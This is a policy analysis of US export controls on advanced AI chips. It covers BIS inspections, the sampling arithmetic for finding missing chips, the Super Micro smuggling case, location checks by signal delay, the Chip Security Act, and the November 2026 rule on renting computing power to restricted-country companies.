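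Megaspeed could well have passed the review if the committee had seen only the documents. Its case is the hardest in the table to judge, and the most important for supporters of exemptions. It had real sites and customers, a partnership with Nvidia, and headquarters in a country with strong export controls. Its dependence on Alibaba would have worried a careful reviewer, but the terms did not forbid Chinese customers. Applicants had to disclose investments from restricted countries, but a loan from a customer's subsidiary might not have counted as an investment.

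After approval, an honest half-yearly inventory report would have revealed a shortfall of 50,000 chips, but a company that was smuggling would have been very unlikely to submit one. The programme would therefore have depended on someone checking the company's figures against shipping records and visiting its sites.

No public case involves a facility that the US government had examined and approved. This is some evidence in favour of exemptions, but few such facilities may ever have existed. American indictments also probably understate leaks from data centres abroad, because prosecutors can easily arrest a seller in Tampa or Houston but may never hear of a data centre operator's employee in Johor who sells chips out of a warehouse.

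None of the companies BIS approved for the UAE list appears in these cases, but the list took effect only in July 2026, so any diversion may not have come to light yet. Megaspeed had been buying chips for about two years before detailed accusations against it became public, and US investigators had been looking at it for much of that time.

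## How well inspections and location checks work

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officials made 54 before a shipment left and 1,786 afterwards. The checks took place in 73 countries and covered all kinds of dual-use goods, so only some can have involved AI chips.

Export control officers, BIS agents at American embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS had 12 of them in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). With that many officers, each would have made about 135 checks a year, or two to three a week.

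BIS's annual report does not give the number of checks that went badly. The best recent figures, from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), cover 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | Meaning | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The user has the item and is complying with the rules | 544 | 80% |
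| Unfavourable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | 94 | 14% |

BIS told the auditors that a non-favourable rate of almost 20% showed the checks were effective. The checks did find suspicious buyers, but BIS picks shipments that look risky, so the rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary buyers divert goods. The State Department runs similar checks on arms exports, and just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

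### Officers, regions and money

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven officers, plus an analyst in Ottawa. BIS has expanded since then, but the list shows that each officer had a large area to cover.

| Post | Officers | Countries listed for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | China, South Korea |
| Frankfurt | 2 | European Union, Switzerland |
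| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Taipei | 1 | Not stated |
| Singapore | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| New Delhi | 1 | India, Pakistan |
| Dubai | 1 | UAE, Israel, Malta |
| Istanbul | 1 | Turkey |
| Helsinki | 1 | Not stated |

One officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. That officer therefore covered four of the five countries that BIS singled out as diversion risks in November 2026, and the fifth, Brazil, had no officer.

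BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026, and it wants 65. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) that his enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and had more leads than they could handle. BIS has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The enforcement unit's share would rise from $122 million to $301 million. The unit had $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to the BIS enforcement chief's testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026).

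More money will not immediately produce experienced inspectors. BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but GAO found in June 2025 that the agency had no long-term plan for the staff it needed.

### What the auditors found

The inspector general's audit of the Russia and Belarus checks found problems in how specialists in Washington chose which shipments to check. They searched millions of records by hand, which a senior official compared to finding a needle in a haystack. One specialist looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most did not know about or use BIS's main document on which transactions are high-risk.

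Record-keeping was also poor. The auditors examined 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting documents in BIS's case system. The specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but they could find nothing for seven, not even the officer's trip report. The auditors concluded that BIS could not really measure how much its checks improved compliance.

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), looked at China and Hong Kong. In fiscal years 2020 to 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports for a check after arrival. Of these cases, 99 were still open months or years later, including 23 in which nobody had made the check. In another 13 of the open cases, the results were unsatisfactory, but specialists had not put the Chinese parties on BIS's watch list, which triggers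 extra screening of later licence applications. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

BIS accepted both recommendations in the China audit and most of those in the earlier one. It refused to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would push officers to rush. It also objected, reasonably, to comparisons with total exports, since most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or harmless.

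For data centres, the weak follow-up is more worrying than the small number of checks. If an officer finds a half-empty server room in Johor and no one acts on the report for two years, the operator can keep buying chips.

### What a visit can establish

An inspector who visits a data centre can confirm that the building exists, that it has enough power and space for the chips its owner bought, and that particular chips are there that day. The visit is little evidence of where the chips will be a month later. Inspectors also cannot tell from a serial number what a chip has computed, and the checks of the 1990s had the same limitation.

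Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 5% of a large site's chips are missing. If an inspector picks a serial number at random from the list of chips that should be there, the operator has a 95% chance of being able to produce that chip. The chance of producing all 60 chips in a random sample is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so checking 60 chips reveals a gap about 95% of the time. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 chips for the same chance of finding a gap.

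These numbers hardly depend on the size of the site, which helps inspectors at very large sites. But even a small percentage of the chips there can be a large number. The next table shows how many chips an inspector would have to check for a 95% chance of noticing that 758 H100s were missing, enough to reach the 12 million TPP threshold in BIS's November rule.

| Chips at the site | Share missing | Chips to check |
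|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6% | About 40 |
| 100,000 | 0.76% | About 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.076% | About 4,000 |

The calculation assumes that chips go missing independently. But thieves and smugglers are more likely to take whole servers, which usually hold eight chips each. An inspector who opens ten servers and reads all 80 serial numbers has made only ten independent checks. If 5% of the servers are missing, the inspector has about a 40% chance of noticing, far lower than if they had checked 80 chips scattered around the building.

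The inspector must also choose which chips to check from the list rather than from the racks. Someone who picks chips from the racks sees only those that are present, so they can confirm many serial numbers without discovering that any chips are missing. The inventory reports that Data Center VEU holders would have filed every six months were useful because they would have supplied such a list. For ordinary buyers, BIS has licence applications and export filings, which show what a company has received over the years but not what it should have in a given building today.

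Inspectors can detect a large shortfall by checking only a few chips. Bloomberg's figures for Megaspeed imply that Nvidia had not located about 37% of the chips the company imported. If those chips were missing and Megaspeed had given inspectors a full list of its chips and their locations, a random check of seven would have found at least one missing about 96% of the time.

These calculations hold only if the records and serial numbers are genuine. If someone has replaced each missing chip with a convincing fake, an inspector who only reads labels will find nothing wrong, whether they check 60 chips or 6,000. Examining chips more closely can therefore help more than checking more of them. If a closer examination exposes a fake half the time and 5% of the chips have been replaced, 60 checks will find at least one fake about 78% of the time.

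### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, the Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to pose as the final user.

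This company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to the indictment. BIS's entire budget request for fiscal 2027 is smaller than that.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of replicas for an August 2025 audit by Super Micro's own compliance staff, and later used some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. It is unclear whether the replicas convinced the Commerce officer.

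Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported. Liaw pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The court had set Liaw's trial for November 2. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) said that the company itself is not a defendant.

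Sun's plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, though it doesn't settle what Liaw and Chang did. If the allegations about the replicas are also true, a favourable inspection is much weaker evidence than the sampling arithmetic suggests. The case is less alarming for supporters of exempt data centres because the replicas were in a rented warehouse, where inspectors would expect servers to be switched off. In a working data centre, an inspector can ask the operator to run a program on any machine.

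Avellar and Grunewald similarly recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, look for tampering and verify the identity of the people showing them around. For stronger proof, they suggest verifying a running chip's identity with the unique cryptographic key that its manufacturer built into it, because a replica would not have that key.

### Alternatives to sending an inspector

Avellar and Grunewald wrote the most detailed recent comparison of ways to check where chips are. They considered methods that the government or companies could introduce within about a year, and rated each for effectiveness, maturity and the access it needs. The ratings are their own judgements, not the results of trials in which anyone tried to hide chips.

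| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Established | Invasive |
| Inspection by fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
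| Random return of chips | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |
| Location check by signal delay | High | Novel | Not invasive |

The low rating for documents makes sense because a smuggler can forge them. The paper gives inspections a high rating but also discusses the Super Micro replicas, so "high" cannot mean that a method is hard to fool in every case. The analysts argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion more costly, and they would combine several checks.

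Inspecting a site by video saves travel. International nuclear inspectors already use cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material between visits. In a building without fixed cameras, an auditor could ask a staff member with a camera to show a particular rack or a handwritten code. The main worry is that AI can now generate a convincing live video of a room that doesn't exist. Unpredictable requests and cameras that cryptographically sign their footage make this harder, but the analysts still consider video less reliable than a visit.

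Inspections of declared sites can miss activity elsewhere. Before the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared and failed to detect its secret weapons programme. Careful inspections of exempt data centres would likewise miss chips sent to an undeclared warehouse.

Under a system of random return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate. Failure to deliver would lead to an investigation. The sampling math is the same as for inspection visits, so if 5% of the chips were missing, 60 requests would probably reveal it.

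Avellar and Grunewald think the burden on operators would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 AI chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, and 60 requests would add 13% to the work. But a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45, so the same 60 requests would more than double the work. The embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

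Asking an owner to return a chip is also a better test of whether they still have it than of where they keep it. Two days is long enough to fly a chip in from another country, so one that arrives on time was still available to the owner but may not have been in the approved building.

Private auditors could carry out most of these checks if BIS accredited them, but no accreditation system exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald do not rate auditors separately from the methods they would use, though they give a medium rating to audits of whether exporters have properly checked their customers. Auditors would relieve BIS's staff shortage, but an auditor whom the operator chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. GAO found a similar problem within government in a 2025 review of firearms exports. BIS relied on staff of another Commerce agency for some end-use checks, without guidance to ensure that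 they were qualified and impartial. BIS could reduce the risk of lenient audits by assigning auditors itself and repeating some of their visits.

### Timing a signal

Signal delay can be used to check a chip's location because no message can travel faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip replies using its secret key, which proves that the reply comes from that chip, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

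Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km in both directions, so the chip is within about 1,000 km:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment at both ends takes time to respond. A cautious inspector would calculate the limit using the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 1,500 km, since radio links and some newer fibres are faster than ordinary fibre.

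Whether that is good enough depends on how far the server is from China. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from the nearest part of China, so a chip that replies to a server there within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. Bangkok is just over 800 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to reply to a server there within about five milliseconds to rule out China on the cautious assumption.

A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby. A slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be broken, switched off, in storage or smuggled into China. Officials would need to set how long a chip can go without replying before its owner has to explain.

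The method can't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap, since the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China without entering service at the supposed buyer's site. But if every exported chip had to report from its approved location within, say, 60 days of delivery, thousands of chips failing to report would have attracted attention long before an inspector arrived. The signal also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a data centre in Malaysia would pass even if all its customers were in Beijing.

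Location checks cost little compared with the price of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Spread over a million chips, the higher running cost is $12.50 per chip each year, while each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

Location checks have been tested less than the high rating might suggest. Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype that worked on H100s. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The software is optional and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. An honest operator might turn it on to keep track of its equipment or to reassure BIS, but a smuggler would presumably leave it off. The software could catch smugglers only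 if BIS or Nvidia required its use as a condition of sale.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026, and the act is due to go into the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass. Eastland reports that the act changed little in the final negotiations. The Korea Times reports that, as of November, the Trump administration had discussed the act with lawmakers but had not endorsed it.

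The committee's version would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which includes software and hardware features and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The department could therefore comply with the law without requiring any chips to report their location.

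Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" does not mean random. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. She is right, and Commerce could address the problem by requiring short-notice visits when it writes the detailed rules.

The chip industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster has nothing in writing.

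Both statements could be true. Nvidia's work on its own software suggests that it can build a location check, but the association is right that the check is untested against a well-funded smuggler.

Security researchers have identified two main weaknesses in location checks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location by having another device answer in its place. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on them. Avellar and Grunewald add that someone who took control of a landmark server could falsify the measurements.

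Scher and Thiergart were considering a US-China agreement that a government might try to cheat on. A reseller with a few hundred servers has far fewer resources than a government, and would have to extract a separate key from each chip. Avellar and Grunewald would also use a dense network of landmark servers and a register of where each chip belongs, so that a faked reply would have to agree with other records. These measures should be enough to stop many small smugglers, but it would be unwise to count on them against Chinese intelligence.

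Nvidia has argued since 2025 that governments should not require hidden controls or remote "kill switches" in chips, because hackers could exploit them. This is a good objection to a switch that disables a chip, but a location check only requires the chip to reply to a message. The check would still add code that could contain flaws, and foreign customers may not believe that the code does nothing else.

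In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman fears that the Chip Security Act and two related bills will drive away chip customers as earlier rules drove away satellite customers. He voted in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as weapons, and foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American rules. He also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

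The satellite precedent shows that export rules can create competitors, but those rules put satellites under the same regime as missiles and fighter jets. A location check would leave most buyers free to order as before. Huawei's sales in China are also weak evidence about customers elsewhere, since American controls already keep Nvidia's best chips out of that market. Better evidence would come from buyers in places like Brazil or Saudi Arabia who had turned down American chips because of tracking.

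### Checks at a known, fixed site

Almost every method works better when officials know which building the chips should be in. For a location check, someone can put a landmark server in the same city. A round trip of one millisecond means the chips are within 100 km of the server if the signal travels through ordinary fibre, or within 150 km on the cautious assumption that it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. That would distinguish Kuala Lumpur from both Singapore and China. A technician could also install cameras once and leave them in place.

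A fixed site also makes it easier to keep the list of serial numbers that an inspector needs to look for missing chips.

Staffing inspections is also manageable if only a few facilities are exempt. BIS expected ten applicants for Data Center VEU status. Inspecting ten sites four times a year would take 40 visits, about 2% of the number of checks BIS made in fiscal 2025. At two minutes a chip, one inspector could check 300 chips in ten hours. Even with 65 officers abroad, BIS could not give the same attention to thousands of universities, small companies and resellers.

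The advantage begins only when the chips reach the data centre. Until then, officials still depend on shipping records and the honesty of the companies involved, unless they count the chips at delivery.

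## Remote use of computing power by restricted users

An operator can pass every inspection and location check and still rent remote access to all its chips to a company that could not lawfully buy one. People who want stricter controls therefore object that an adversary can use even a perfectly guarded facility.

### What renting gives a user

A company that rents chips sends its data and code to the data centre over a network, runs the code there and downloads the results. If it is training a model, it mainly wants the weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at eight bits each, take up about one terabyte. The company could download them in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection and then run the model elsewhere.

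A customer who rents chips still can't resell them, take them apart, move them to a secret site or keep them when the contract ends. The provider can also cut off service, though how much this harms the customer depends on what it is using the chips for at the time. A company that uses them to answer its own customers' questions loses that service at once. A company halfway through training a model loses time, but it can resume on other chips if it has saved copies of the unfinished model. A company that has already downloaded the finished model's weights loses only future computing capacity.

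The provider must also be willing to cut off the customer, which is less likely when that customer brings in much of its revenue, as Alibaba may have done for Megaspeed. American officials have more influence over data centres in the United States, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, says this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries. If so, the companies see American supervision as a real drawback.

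### Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad

According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It says Chinese companies probably also rent chips inside the United States, but there is much less information about that.

The best figures come from two deals described in *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by Introl, which sells data centre services. INF Tech, a Chinese company, rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, arranged $1.2 billion of contracts for 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese provider. If all these chips were B200s, INF Tech had the equivalent of about 5,200 H100s, and Tencent's contracts covered the equivalent of about 34,000. By comparison, the smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper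 got 1,776 chips to China.

These contracts are better evidence of how much computing power Chinese companies could use than of how they used it. Neither contract shows that a particular model was developed in a particular data centre, and Tencent may not have received all the chips at once.

BIS had asked for comments as early as October 2023 on how to deal with cloud services that customers use to train AI, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). According to Mondaq, BIS warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses. It also warned that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training models that might support such uses, though ordinary commercial training could continue.

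BIS could also have limited renting through conditions on export licences. The Carnegie Endowment says BIS had not historically used this power, though licences for data centres in the UAE did include such limits. Exporters to Malaysia and Indonesia usually needed no licence, so BIS usually had no licence to attach conditions to.

### Section 744.24

On November 19, 2026, BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, in any foreign country, that provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or Group D:5. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS was worried about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance.

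The rule also applies to operators. If a data centre in Germany starts renting 800 H100s to Tencent next year, BIS will treat the change of use as a transfer, and the operator will need a licence even though no chip has moved. The exemptions for trusted companies don't remove this requirement, so Microsoft would need a licence to do the same in Abu Dhabi.

National Law Review points out that the rule's text doesn't cover chips installed in data centres inside the United States, because they have not been exported. A Chinese company could apparently rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering a requirement that applies to 800 in Germany.

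Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power at "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If three linked sites each give a Chinese company 300 H100s, BIS counts 14.2 million TPP in total, rather than the 4.7 million it would count for each site if they operated separately.

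Because TPP is a rate, the threshold is a poor measure of how much work a customer can do. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s all year stays below it, but one that rents 1,000 for a day exceeds it, even though the first gets about 255 times as many chip-hours.

**Customers acting for others.** BIS also counts access by a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer trains models for a company from a restricted country, helps to train them or provides models to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that data centres may have to ask customers what they do for their own clients, and change their contracts to get the answers. For example, a Singaporean software firm that rents 800 H100s and sells a model to a Chinese bank could bring the data centre it rents from under the rule.

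Exporters must obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from Macau or a Group D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. An exporter that ships without a licence must also tell the buyer that exceeding the 12 million TPP limit requires permission, and keep a record of the notice, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

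Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. Officials will decide on applications case by case, so some of these arrangements may continue.

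The rule exempts computing power that a customer uses only for recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content. ByteDance could therefore rent chips to choose which videos to show people, but not to generate videos. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier made. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the exemption contradicts BIS's introduction to the rule, which says that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. The exemption is also hard to police, since the same chips can train a language model overnight.

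BIS claims that a separate control, section 744.23, has covered some renting since 2023. It requires a licence for chips supplied "for an entity" from a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says this includes a remote customer that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Suppose a data centre with 400 H100s rents 250 of them to a Chinese company. The customer gets about 4 million TPP, far below the new threshold, but uses 62.5% of the capacity. On BIS's reading, the exporter needs a licence if it supplies the chips for that rental.

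### A shared research facility

These rules are harder to apply at a scientific computing centre, where hundreds of people may share a machine. Suppose a centre in Italy has 4,000 H100s, or 63 million TPP in total, and the following groups use some of the chips at the same time.

| User | H100s | Million TPP | Does the use count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian subsidiary of Chinese company A | 500 | 7.9 | Yes |
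| Chinese company B, unrelated to A | 400 | 6.3 | Yes |
| Italian start-up training a model for Chinese company C | 300 | 4.7 | Yes, if the centre or its supplier knows |
| Chinese university | 600 | 9.5 | Unclear |
| Visiting Chinese researcher working for the centre | 50 | 0.8 | Probably not |

No single user exceeds 12 million TPP. But companies A and B together use 14.2 million, and the start-up brings the total to 19 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule doesn't make clear whether to combine separate restricted customers. The centre needs a licence if BIS combines them, but not if it counts each corporate group separately. It is also unclear how to count chips that several users use in turn. A cautious centre would calculate both totals and ask BIS.

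Most of the law firms describe the rule as covering "companies", which would ordinarily leave out a public university. But Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes it as covering "entities", including those located in China or owned by people there, which would certainly include a university. The wording matters because if the Chinese university counts and BIS combines users, the total rises to 28.5 million TPP. BIS could settle this in a sentence when it revises the rule. Until then, many centres will probably treat Chinese universities as if the rule covered them, which could end some harmless collaborations. Other controls may apply anyway if a university is on the Entity List or works for the military.

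A Chinese researcher is not a Chinese company, and citizenship alone doesn't mean the researcher is working for one. The visitor in the table is doing the Italian centre's research. But if the visitor used the account to train a model for Tencent, the centre would be providing computing power "for" a Chinese company. The risk is greater when visitors go home and keep their accounts, because the centre may no longer know whom they work for.

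It is also unclear whether the rule covers joint projects, such as the Arabic language model that a KAUST mathematician launched with two Chinese research institutions. Publishing a model for anyone to download could also be read as providing it to Chinese companies. BIS probably did not mean to cover open publication, but a centre's lawyers would want written confirmation.

### The customer checks for H200s in China

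The United States also lets some advanced chips into China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, an exporter can apply to sell Nvidia's H200s to an approved Chinese buyer. The bureau announced that the exporter must show that the buyer has export compliance procedures, including customer screening. The screening is meant to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

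For an H200 sale, officials know that the chips are going to China, and they rely on the Chinese buyer to keep out other users, such as the military. The H200 policy lets officials examine the buyer's procedures before shipment. Section 744.24 concerns data centres outside China, and the exporter must find out whether the data centres' customers include Chinese companies. It applies to many more data centres than the H200 policy, but in countries with no other licence requirement, officials may never see a data centre's procedures unless someone applies for a licence.

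The H200 checks are probably harder to enforce, and the Institute for Security and Technology also expects enforcement problems with the H200 policy. A Chinese cloud company can write a good screening policy and then ignore it when a military laboratory asks for computing time. American officials would need the company's records to detect this, and China restricted visits by American inspectors for years. They have a better chance of getting the records in Italy or Malaysia, though they may still need the local government's help.

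Under the combined policies, a Chinese company might get permission to own 1,000 H200s in Shanghai, while a Malaysian data centre would need separate permission to rent the same number to that company. This is odd because renting may be better for security, since the provider can cut off the customer.

### Auditing computing power

An auditor starts with the data centre's records of which account used which chips, and when. The auditor can multiply the number of chips each customer used by the TPP of each chip to find that customer's computing power, then compare the records with invoices and contracts. Katten advises data centres to keep a running total for each customer group across linked sites. It also recommends contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and give the operator the right to audit, suspend or terminate a customer.

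An auditor can also check whether the records are complete. The Italian centre's 4,000 chips provide 2.88 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records show 2.3 million hours of work for named customers and 300,000 idle hours, the other 280,000 hours are unexplained, equivalent to 389 chips running all month for somebody the centre hasn't named. If the operator claims that those chips were idle too, the auditor can check the electricity use, because busy chips consume much more power than idle ones.

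This kind of audit measures quantities well but is much worse at establishing who a customer is. Ten shell companies could each rent 100 H100s for the same Chinese buyer, and every account would look small. To link them, the auditor would have to notice, for example, that they paid from the same bank account or used the same training data. An honest operator may not see much either, since customers who rent whole servers often control all the software on them. Reading a customer's code to find out its purpose would put off companies with trade secrets and hospitals with patient records.

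Before the November rule, cloud providers had less reason to keep such records. Export Compliance Daily's *Researchers Caution Against Restricting Chinese Access to Cloud Computing Services* (2023) described a report on why cloud controls might not work, partly because providers did not have to collect data on customers' locations. The new rule gives data centres that want more American chips a stronger reason to know who their customers are. It has less effect on a data centre that has already bought all the chips it needs, although its operator can still break the law by serving a restricted customer.

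### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS had long treated remote access as outside its rules, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the agency took a similar view of software. A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

BIS can defend the new rule as a control on how foreign buyers use American chips, a subject its regulations already covered. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing limits on selling chips to the same companies.

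WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of this. The chips stay in the same building and only the customer changes, so the rule looks a lot like regulating a service. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

BIS's case seems strongest for new exports, because the exporter knows about the planned use when it ships the chips. The case is weaker for chips that were already installed when BIS changed its position, and weakest for the claim that section 744.23 has covered majority remote users since 2023. National Law Review mocks that claim and points out that BIS never expressly said in the 2023 rule that "for an entity" included renting. It is also hard to see why BIS called such training a red flag in 2025 if some of it was already illegal without a licence.

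The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS firmer authority over remote access by treating some of it as an export that needs a licence. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed its own version. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, Wise (2026) told companies to expect closer scrutiny of cloud contracts with foreign users, especially those with possible ties to China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the act is also meant to clarify that BIS's authority covers some foreign use of computers inside the United States, which section 744.24 does not cover.

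The act could cover more than rented chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that the act's definition of cloud services includes managed services for training, adjusting or running AI models. Depending on the final wording, BIS might be able to control access to American models as well as to the chips they run on. That would affect far more scientists, since many use finished models through a website without renting chips.

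Lawyers who advise the industry mostly find the November rule workable but burdensome. Katten considers it good news for data centres in allied countries, which can keep buying American chips for ordinary customers. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to struggle to measure computing power across all their customers.

The 2023 report's main objection was that the United States would act alone. It predicted that a control on American sellers would hurt American companies most, while foreign providers could avoid it by taking Americans off their China sales teams. BIS has avoided much of this problem by tying the rule to the chips, so a Japanese provider with Nvidia hardware must comply even if it employs no Americans. A provider could still avoid the rule by switching to Chinese chips, if it can get enough good ones.

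### What an exemption must ask about accounts

In its guidance on the Data Center VEU, BIS told the owner of the chips to apply, but recognised that another company might control the logins. The owner can't keep its promises about customers if another company creates the accounts, so an exemption should bind that company too. It should require:

- checks on who owns and controls each customer, repeated when the ownership changes
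- accounts in the names of individuals, which close when their job or project ends
- no resale or sharing of access unless the new user passes the same checks
- a running total of computing power for each restricted group, and for all of them together, across linked sites
- records that an outside auditor can compare with the facility's total capacity
- the ability to suspend an account immediately, and a duty to tell BIS why.

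The published terms of the UAE list require none of this. Section 744.24 still applies there, but an operator can comply with it while keeping much poorer records than these.

The checks could be lighter for small facilities. A university cluster with 128 H100s has 2 million TPP, so it can't exceed the threshold on its own even if every user works for a Chinese company. Its managers would mainly need to know whether it is linked to a larger system and whether one restricted company uses more than half of it. At a national centre with 4,000 chips, a student who can reserve only eight at a time needs much less scrutiny than a group that can reserve 800.
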